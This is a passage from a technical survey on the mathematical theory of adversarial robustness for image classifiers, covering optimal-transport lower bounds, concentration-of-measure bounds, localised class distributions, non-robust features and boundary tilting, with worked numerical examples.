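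The rounding step is essential. A classifier that compares the unrounded sum with d/2 also has zero clean error on the binary inputs, but it fails on over 99% of them at the same budget. Shifting every coordinate by 0.05 changes the sum by 39, while the sum's standard deviation is 14. Both are Bayes classifiers for this distribution, and they differ only at inputs that never occur in the data.

Rounding gives much weaker protection in the ℓ2 norm, because an adversary can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. Rounding removes a change of 0.49 at each of 784 pixels, which has an ℓ2 norm of 13.7, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of only 5 can flip 99 pixels.

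### Overlapping classes

Class separation is not informative when classes overlap. It is zero for any two Gaussian classes, because both distributions extend over the whole space. Yet in the earlier example with a mean of length 12, the robust error at ε = 2 was below 10⁻²³. In such cases, the robust error depends on how much of the data lies close to the other class.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show how to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve on two classes. If a positive and a negative example lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, and any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. If there are N equally likely examples, and M is the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using any example twice, every classifier has a robust error of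 at least M/N.

Some classifier also achieves this error. By the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings, we can choose M examples so that every pair within 2ε includes at least one of them. If we remove those M examples, the remaining examples of opposite classes are all more than 2ε apart. The nearest-example classifier built from the remaining examples labels them all correctly under any perturbation up to ε.

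Six points on a line are enough to show the method. Let the positive examples be at 0, 1 and 4, and the negative examples at 0.8, 1.8 and 6. With ε = 0.5, a positive and a negative example can form a pair if they are at most 1 apart. Three pairs qualify:

- 0 and 0.8
- 1 and 0.8
- 1 and 1.8

We can match 0 with 0.8 and 1 with 1.8, so M is 2 and the lowest robust error is 2/6. If we started with the closest pair, 1 and 0.8, no other pair would be left, and we would underestimate the lowest robust error as 1/6.

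To build a classifier with this error, we allow it to misclassify the examples at 1 and 0.8, since each of the three pairs contains at least one of them. The nearest-example classifier built from the other four points has boundaries at 0.9, 2.9 and 5. Each of these four points is at least 0.9 from the nearest boundary, so a perturbation of size ε = 0.5 can't cause an error on any of them.

Repeating the matching for other budgets gives the lowest robust error as a function of ε:

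| Budget ε | Matched pairs | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.1 to below 0.4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| from 0.4 to below 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 or more | 3 | 1/2 |

The class separation of 0.2 only tells us where the first error appears, at ε = 0.1.

For continuous distributions, the matching becomes an optimal transport problem. We move the probability of one class onto that of the other so that as little as possible moves farther than 2ε. If T is the smallest fraction that must move farther than 2ε, and the classes are equally common, the lowest robust error is (1 − T)/2. For round Gaussian classes, this gives the same formula as in the previous section. Dohmatob's lower bounds also come from optimal transport.

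Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three datasets. They chose classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. In the ℓ∞ norm, the lowest robust error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. For CIFAR-10, it was zero up to about 0.2, while existing defences had only worked up to 0.1.

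They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples found by attacking it as it learns. In the ℓ2 norm, it stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. But the matching showed that CIFAR-10 needs a much larger ℓ2 budget than the other two before the lowest robust error reaches 50%. So training failed at the smallest budget on the dataset whose classes are furthest apart by this measure.

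The matching only covers two classes. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a condition for finite datasets with any number of classes. A classifier has a robust error of at most δ exactly when we can pick a share 1 − δ of the examples such that the classifier gives every point within ε of each one that example's correct label. Chu notes that searching for such a set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large dataset.

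### Finite samples and trained networks

A finite sample can be well separated even if the distribution isn't. Two Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, but a sample from them almost certainly contains no two identical points, so its class separation is positive. The separation can only shrink as the sample grows. The randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images are an extreme case, since their classes have the same distribution.

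Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove anything about the whole distribution, but they argue that any images of different classes that are very close together are too rare to appear in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image from another class. If test images are independent draws from the distribution, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of new images lie that close to one.

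This is good evidence that examples from different classes are rarely very close together, but it doesn't give us a robust classifier. The proof for the nearest-example classifier applies only when x is one of the stored examples, so it doesn't cover new photographs. A new photograph may be far from every training image, including those of its own class, and the nearest one may well have the wrong label.

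Another objection is that a robust classifier may exist that no training method can find. Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary network architectures can at least represent one, by training networks with access to the test images. At the budgets in the table, these networks correctly classified 99.98% of attacked test images for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. The architectures can therefore fit these particular images robustly, but because the test images were used in training, the result is little evidence of robustness on unseen images.

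Without that access, the results were much worse. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 44% on attacked test images. TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output under small perturbations, had the best result without additional techniques, at 49%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised this to 52%. Frank cites 71% for nearly the same budget, which is still far below what the dataset's separation would allow.

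Separation doesn't predict which dataset is easier for trained networks either. With the same version of TRADES and the same budget, accuracy on attacked images was 58% for SVHN and 49% for CIFAR-10, although SVHN's separation is less than half of CIFAR-10's.

One likely reason for the gap is a lack of data. Xiong and colleagues conclude from their survey that training a model to be both accurate and robust takes more examples than training it only to be accurate. Computation can also be an obstacle. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that for some tasks, no efficient algorithm that accesses the data only through statistical averages can learn a robust classifier. The proof concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of image classification.

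More data does help in theory. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study a general model in which a cost function penalizes the adversary for moving examples. They prove that, under conditions on the cost function and the distribution, the most robust classifier for a sample converges to the most robust one for the distribution as the sample grows.

### How far the most robust boundary moves

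The earlier Gaussian examples showed that the most robust boundary can differ from the Bayes boundary. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound the distance between the two boundaries for two classes. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

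The result assumes that the data have positive density everywhere, so there is no gap between the classes. It also assumes that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

The two Gaussian clouds of unequal size from the first section are an example of the smooth case. The most robust boundary is 0.029 standard deviations from the Bayes boundary at ε = 0.1 and 0.061 at ε = 0.2, so doubling ε roughly doubles the distance between the two boundaries.

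A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the square root comes from. Suppose we cut off a corner of the boundary to a depth h. The area that changes label is proportional to h², and the difference between the class densities there is at most proportional to h, so the clean error rises by about h³. But the cut also shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h. The examples at risk lie in a band of width ε along the boundary, so shortening it removes about εh of robust error. The cut reduces robust error overall as long as h³ is smaller than εh, so the depth can be up to about √ε.

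An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)). For d = 784 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 0.994, so the bound was almost useless for images. With the same values, the new factors are 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for boundaries with corners. But the constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to d and depends on the densities. It can be large for distributions like the flat Gaussian example, where the Bayes boundary is almost horizontal but the most robust boundary at ε = 0.2 is vertical.

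Morris and colleagues also extend the result to finite samples, but they require about ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹¹⁷⁶ images. The number is this large because the proof requires samples throughout a full-dimensional region of pixel space, whereas real photographs occupy only a tiny part of it.

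## How spread out the data are, and when small perturbations become unavoidable

If the examples of a class filled pixel space evenly, no classifier could be robust to small ℓ2 perturbations on most of them. This follows from concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that holds half of it. Whether this property matters for real photographs depends on how widely each class is spread.

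### Half a sphere

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, with its southern half coloured red, 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of the red half, measured along the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the share is 99.9%.

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates each one is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point lies close to the equator, wherever we draw it.

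An isoperimetric inequality extends the result to other shapes. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, the half sphere gains the least area when we add every point within a distance ε. So for any set that covers at least half of a sphere in n dimensions, the share of the sphere farther than ε from it is at most

√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Suppose a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the sphere. Its other labels then cover more than half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within a short distance of a point with one of those other labels, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

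### A bound for the unit cube

Images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 are points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, which has volume 1. Suppose the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and a classifier gives that class at most half of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random example of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, with probability at least

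1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof has four steps.

1. Start with a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions instead of the cube. Of all sets with probability 1/2, a half-space grows the least when we add every point within a distance t, and it grows to Φ(t). Any set with probability 1/2 or more therefore grows to at least Φ(t).
2. Apply Φ to each coordinate. This turns a Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so every distance shrinks by a factor of at least √(2π), which is about 2.5. Two Gaussian vectors within √(2π)ε of each other end up within ε of each other in the cube.
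3. A set that fills at least half of the cube therefore grows to a volume of at least Φ(√(2π)ε) when we add every point within ε. The volume left over is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), and a standard estimate of the Gaussian tail puts this below exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. The region where the classifier returns other labels fills at least half of the cube. An example is safe only if it lies in the volume left over when that region grows by ε. The density of the class is at most U, so the probability of a safe example is at most U times the leftover volume.

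The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent where it should have π, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct. The sum rule from the earlier cube example confirms that the printed bound is too strong. In high dimensions, about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube's volume lies on the positive side of the rule's boundary and more than 1.5 away from it. The printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ for this volume, and the corrected formula gives 9 × 10⁻⁵.

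At ε = 1, the leftover volume is at most 0.7% of the cube in any number of dimensions. This perturbation is small compared with the distance between images. Two random points in a 784-dimensional cube are typically about 11 apart.

The same bound holds for the ℓ∞ norm, because a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm never exceeds its ℓ2 norm. But the bound is weak at realistic budgets. At ε = 0.05, step 3 only guarantees that a set filling half the cube grows to fill 55% of it. Under the first-coordinate rule, the set grows by almost exactly this much, so no stronger guarantee can hold for every classifier.

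Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for attacks that can change at most k pixel values, each by any amount. The probability is then at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). With 784 pixels and U = 2, changing 60 of them is enough for 96% of the class.

### Peak density

U is the only quantity in the cube bound that describes the data. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the class fills the whole cube evenly. A class that fills half of the cube evenly has U = 2, so at most 1.4% of its examples are safe at ε = 1.

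Two classes can instead fill smaller cubes, one with every coordinate between 0 and 0.4 and the other with every coordinate between 0.6 and 1. With 784 coordinates, U is then 2.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³¹², and the bound is negative, and so uninformative, until ε reaches 15.1. The sum rule separates these classes without error, and the average distance to its boundary is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. With the same number of classes and dimensions, that distance is only 0.23 when the data fill the whole cube.

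Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, give a result that seems to need no assumption about the data. They count all possible images of a given size equally. For any class that holds at most half of all possible 224 by 224 colour images, changing fewer than 600 of an image's 150,528 values is enough to change the label of about 98% of the images in that class.

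Counting all images equally assumes a uniform distribution, though, and nearly all of these images look like random noise. Photographs are such a small fraction that every one of them could be among the safe 2%. Dai and Gifford use a version of the sum rule to show that their limit is close to the best possible for this distribution.

### Concentric spheres and generative models

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study data on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One class is uniform over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3. Their theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, and it limits the average distance from an example to the nearest error on the same sphere. If the classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong, this distance is at most about

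Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Doubling the limit requires an error rate of about two in a million. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to an error was only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier without errors, and these data allow one. As *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out, the two spheres are perfectly separable. A classifier that checks whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, and its boundary is 0.15 from every example in any number of dimensions. (The 0.18 above is not comparable, because it only counts errors on the inner sphere itself, whereas the 0.15 is a step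 straight outwards.)

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in length average out. The network misclassifies only points that lie mostly along axes with the wrong length. These points are extremely rare, but an adversary can find them.

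Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function g generates the data. Its input z is a standard Gaussian vector with d entries, and moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class holds more than half of the data, the share of examples with an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most η is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

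At η = 2L, this share is 83%. If we scale the images to have the same average norm as z, that norm is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of norm 2 is then 20% of the average image norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. The proof uses the first two steps of the cube proof, with g in place of the function that applies Φ to each coordinate. Uniform data on the cube are therefore a special case, with L = 1/√(2π).

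Smoothness is the crucial assumption because it means small steps can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Suppose instead that g adds 10 to the first coordinate of z when that coordinate is positive and subtracts 10 when it is negative. The two halves of the data are then at least 20 apart. A version of the theorem covers generators with jumps, but here it gives no guarantee for perturbations smaller than 20. If the label is the sign of the first coordinate, a classifier that outputs this sign withstands every perturbation smaller than 10.

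The difference between 10 and 20 arises because an adversary can leave the set of images that g can produce. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this freedom need not reduce the size of the perturbations a classifier can withstand by more than half. Suppose a classifier withstands perturbations of size r within that set. If we replace each input with the nearest image that g can produce before classifying it, the combined classifier withstands any perturbation of size up to r/2.

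They also conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

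### Localised classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) study what properties a distribution must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution "concentrated" if most of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−an), for some constants C and a. Concentration in this sense is almost the opposite of the even spread behind the cube theorem, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the word "localised" instead.

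Pal and colleagues scale the data to fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. They prove that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·exp(−εn). This is because an example of that class that withstands every perturbation of size ε must lie at least ε inside A, the region where the classifier returns that class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on how much a set grows when we expand it, and it implies that the points at least ε inside A fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A's volume. With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁻³⁶ of A's volume.

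This condition is easy to meet because the proof also assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 from the edge of the ball. That assumption alone confines them to a ball of radius 0.9. The smaller ball has only 0.9ⁿ of the original volume, so all such data are localised.

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues note that all the classes could lie in the same small region, in which case even an accurate classifier might not exist. Localisation can also fail to help when the classes don't overlap. Suppose a flat boundary through the centre of the ball of radius 0.9 divides it into two halves, and each class fills one half evenly. Both classes are localised, and the boundary separates them without error. But in 784 dimensions, 99.8% of the examples lie within 0.1 of this boundary. We can match each of them with its mirror image in the other class,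 so by the matching argument in the previous section, every classifier has a robust error of at least 49.9% at ε = 0.1.

The classes must therefore also be separated. Suppose each class has a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction κ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then has robust error of at most δ + κ. It assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's region and no other's.

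The regions can even cross. In another of the paper's examples, each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and one class fills a thin slab around x₁ = 0 while the other fills a thin slab around x₂ = 0. If the slabs have thickness 0.01, some classifier has a robust error of at most 0.005 + 2ε in any number of dimensions, a bound of 4.5% at ε = 0.02.

### The spherical cap

Pal and colleagues also construct a distribution on the sphere for which the sphere theorem gives no guarantee. The sphere has radius 1, and distances are measured along its surface. The first class lies in a small cap around a point P, and its examples are equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

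In high dimensions, very little of the cap's area is close to P, so spreading the data evenly by distance from P makes the density infinite at P. The sphere theorem's guarantee then no longer applies to the first class. The theorem does not cover the second class either, because an accurate classifier assigns more than half of the sphere to that class.

A boundary along the edge of the cap separates the classes without error. With perturbations of size up to ε = 0.02, an adversary can move a fifth of the first class across it. Nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.5 from the cap, which is too far for these perturbations to cross, so the robust error is about 10%.

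These distances depend heavily on how the first class is spread within the cap. Its examples are 0.05 from the edge on average. If they filled the cap evenly, the average distance in 100 dimensions would be 0.001, because nearly all of the cap's area is close to its edge.

However, we can make the classifier much more robust by moving the boundary outwards from the edge to a distance of 0.6 from P, where the second class has almost no examples. In 100 dimensions, this boundary's clean error and its robust error at ε = 0.4 are both below one in a million. Both bounds hold however the first class is distributed within the cap. A localised class with empty space around it therefore allows a robust classifier, but requiring zero clean error can still force the boundary very close to the data.

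### Localisation in real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation for three sets of images at several resolutions: photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), and pictures from ten image generators (ResynthDB). They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. They then calculated λ from

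volume of the box = exp(−λn),

where n is the number of pixel values. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ), so a larger λ means a narrower box.

If a class fills its box evenly, its density is exp(λn) everywhere in the box. If it fills the box unevenly, the peak density U is even higher. To put this into the cube bound, let s be the root-mean-square change per pixel value, so that ε = s√n. The bound is then at best

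1 − exp(n(λ − πs²))/(2πs√n).

When images have thousands of pixel values, the exponential is enormous unless πs² is at least about as large as λ. The bound is therefore informative only when s is above about √(λ/π). For Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, λ averages 1.53, so this threshold is about 0.70. The table gives the threshold for the other resolutions.

| Food-30 resolution | Pixel values n | Average λ | Mean side of the box | Smallest s at which the bound gives information |
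|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.53 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 2.27 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A change of 0.70 is 70% of the range from black to white. An adversary never needs more than 0.5, which is enough to turn every image mid-grey. At all four resolutions, the bound is informative only at budgets where robustness is already impossible. The successful attacks in the same study typically had an s between 0.001 and 0.01 and needed smaller changes at higher resolutions, so the cube theorem cannot explain why they succeeded.

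The other two sets show the same trend. As image size increased from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space, their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the data some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This may not help much, because noise of up to 0.1 in either direction turns a single image into a box with sides of 0.2. The box's λ is 1.61, so s would still have to be above 0.72.

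The measurements of λ are rough. A box around a class probably contains a lot of empty space, which makes λ too low, while a box around too few images is too narrow, which makes λ too high. The method needs more images than there are pixel values in each image, but Food-30 has only 500 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 60 altered versions of each image using rotations, crops, filters and compression, giving 30,000 per class. Even if these were independent samples from a Gaussian distribution, a sample this small would raise λ by about 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. Altered copies of the same photograph are not independent, so the true effect could be larger.

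Some of the rise in λ with resolution may therefore come from the method. But the cube bound would be uninformative even if the estimates were far too high. At s = 0.1, it is informative only if λ is below about 0.03, and the measured λ at the lowest resolution is 0.82.

The classes also share most of this localisation. For all of Food-30 together, λ was 0.65 at 32 by 32 pixels and 1.86 at 96 by 96, not far below the averages for single classes. Photographs of food are a tiny part of all possible images, but we can't infer from this how far pizzas are from macarons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test whether real image distributions are both localised and well separated.

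## Which features a trained classifier uses, and where that puts its boundary

On Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces, successful attacks on a convolutional network were about a quarter the size of those on the Bayes classifier. The distribution was the same for both classifiers, so the gap came from the features the network had learned and where it had put its boundary. The data still influence the network's features and boundary, because they determine which features predict the label and which directions in pixel space contain no examples.

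### From feature space to pixel space

Most neural networks end in a linear classifier that acts on features computed by the earlier layers. The formula for linear boundaries therefore gives the distance from an example to the boundary in feature space, which is called the feature-space margin. To convert it to a distance in pixels, we need the Lipschitz constant of the feature map φ. This is the smallest number L for which

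‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for all inputs x and x′, so it is the most that the feature map can stretch any distance.

If the margin is m, a perturbation r that changes the label must move the features by at least m. It can move them by at most L‖r‖, so

‖r‖ ≥ m/L.

With a margin of 5, the smallest adversarial perturbation is guaranteed to have a norm of 5 or more if L is 1, but of only 0.5 or more if L is 10.

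The margin alone does not determine the distance to the boundary in pixels, because multiplying every feature by 10 increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant tenfold and leaves that distance unchanged. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rates networks by how far apart the classes lie in feature space and how tightly each class clusters there. It reports a strong correlation between this rating and the success rate of attacks across ten architectures. Such a rating is reliable only if the networks stretch distances by similar amounts.

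The guarantee m/L can also be far too low. Chen and colleagues describe an early method that multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers, which usually gives a loose bound. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For a margin of 5, the product gives a guarantee of only 0.05, while the true constant gives 5. Later methods use local constants, which only cover inputs near the example.

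A quicker estimate uses the scores directly. Let g(x) be the gap between the highest score and the score of another class. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel, and treating g as linear near x gives

ℓ2 distance ≈ g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂.

Dividing the gap by the size of its gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier, but can fail for a curved one. For example, a classifier with a single input x might have the gap g(x) = 1 + 0.5 sin(100x). At x = 0 the gap is 1 and the gradient is 50, so the estimated distance is 0.02. But the gap never falls below 0.5, so no perturbation changes the label.

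### Predictive features that small changes can reverse

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the label y is 1 or −1. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 and equals the label in 90% of examples. The second is 0.05 or −0.05, and its sign always matches the label's.

A classifier that uses the sign of the second coordinate makes no errors on clean data. But an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can reverse that sign in every example, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that uses the first coordinate has an error of 10%, both on clean data and against this adversary.

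*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al.) defines a feature f as any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has made y·f(x) as small as possible for each example. A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is positive and its robust usefulness is negative.

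In the example, the first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which drops to 0.7 under attack. Scaling the second coordinate to variance 1 multiplies it by 20. Its usefulness is then 1, and the adversary lowers it by 20 × 0.1 = 2, to −1. Training for clean accuracy favours the second coordinate because it is more useful without an attack.

On these data, a classifier cannot be both error-free and robust. All four combinations of signs occur, so a classifier that makes no errors has to follow the second coordinate, which gives it a robust error of 100%. Ilyas and colleagues find that robust training can also rule out the most accurate classifier in their model, and they cite a similar conclusion by Tsipras and colleagues in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

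The conflict disappears if the first coordinate always agrees with the label. The classes are then 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and a classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors under perturbations smaller than 1. The separations that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that common image datasets resemble this case.

But training may still find a fragile classifier. On the separated data, the linear classifier with the widest ℓ2 margin has weights proportional to (1, 0.05), and its ℓ∞ distance is 0.95. If we first rescale each coordinate to variance 1, as is common before training, both coordinates become equally large and get equal weights. In the original coordinates those weights are (1, 20), and the ℓ∞ distance is 2/21, or 0.095. The rescaling is a feature map with a Lipschitz constant of 20, and it makes the distance ten times smaller without changing the clean error.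 Ilyas and colleagues describe another separated distribution on which standard training gives an accurate but fragile classifier and robust training gives an accurate and robust one.

### When the data's metric disagrees with the ℓ2 norm

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ. Up to constants, the loss in this model is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an example to the mean of its class. The adversary tries to raise the loss but pays a price of C times the squared ℓ2 norm of its perturbation. (The printed theorem leaves out the square, but its formula requires it.)

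Along a direction with variance s, the adversary's best move is to multiply the example's offset from the mean by Cs/(Cs − 1). The smaller the variance, the larger this factor. On average, each direction adds

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1

to the loss. With C = 20 and two directions of variance 1, the loss rises by 0.22. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, it rises by 3.05, and nearly all of this comes from the direction with variance 0.1. For a fixed total variance, the rise is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the Mahalanobis distance is then proportional to the ℓ2 norm.

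This formula does not include the class means, so it describes the loss and not the label. Low variance along a direction makes the label easy to change only if the classifier relies on that direction, as the Bayes classifier did in the flat Gaussian example.

Robust training in this model still learns the true means, but it replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the adversary's budget grows. At λ = 10, variances of 1.9 and 0.1 become 2.10 and 0.26, so their ratio falls from 19 to 8. A coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so the low-variance coordinate loses much of its influence on the label.

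### Training on relabelled images

To test whether networks use non-robust features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class and trained a new network on the relabelled images. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.

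The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class always the next one in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge, because dogs make up more than half of its ImageNet categories. The labels in the last two rows look wrong to a person, so most of what the networks learned must have come from the perturbations.

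The last row is the stronger evidence. With random targets, a perturbation might also slightly change features that people can see, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found this produced a small amount of accuracy. With the fixed rule, the visible content of every training image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from this content would misclassify the test images. The trained network classified 43.7% of them correctly.

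The result does not extend to every adversarial perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. Training on images with these perturbations did not produce a good classifier, so some perturbations exploit peculiarities of a single network rather than predictive patterns in the data.

### Directions the data leave undetermined

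A boundary can also come close to the data along a direction that has nothing to do with the label, as in the first section's example of data on a horizontal axis. If one class is the point (1, 0) and the other is (−1, 0), every boundary of the form

x₁ + t·x₂ = 0

separates them without error. The ℓ2 distance from either point to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which falls from 1 when t is 0 to 0.1 when t is about 9.95.

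Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this boundary tilting in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, and measure it by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line through the two class means. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, its distance from each mean is half the distance between the means, multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At t = 9.95, the angle is 84°.

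Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy very little, even if the data vary slightly along the extra direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the data have variance 1 along one direction and 10⁻⁶ along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of examples, while the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its original value. By the same formula, a tilt of 88° would change about 1% of the labels and reduce the distance to about 3%.

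They also give an example without any tilt. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the left half. To change its answer, an adversary has to turn the right half grey, which takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 or an ℓ2 change of about 35. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes.

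The Bayes classifier for the flat Gaussian distribution also has a tilt of 84°. The distribution's low-variance coordinate predicts the label very well, so removing the tilt would reduce accuracy, whereas in the two-point example it would not. Tanay and Griffin separate these cases by comparing a classifier's tilt with that of the most accurate classifier. If its tilt is larger, some other classifier is at least as accurate and more robust. They attribute the strongest adversarial examples to this excess tilt, which they regard as overfitting, and they find that stronger regularisation reduces it in SVMs.

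Ilyas and colleagues disagree that overfitting is the main cause. Networks trained on their relabelled images learned patterns that also worked on ordinary test images, which would not happen if the perturbations only exploited chance features of the training sample. Both causes can operate in the same network, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributes.

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. In their experiment with two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, more robust models had boundaries closer to perpendicular to the line between the means. Ilyas and colleagues note that this exact statement does not hold in more than two dimensions.

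### Why training leaves the tilt in place

Gradient descent changes a linear classifier's weights by adding multiples of the training examples. If a coordinate is zero in every example, its weight keeps its random initial value throughout training.

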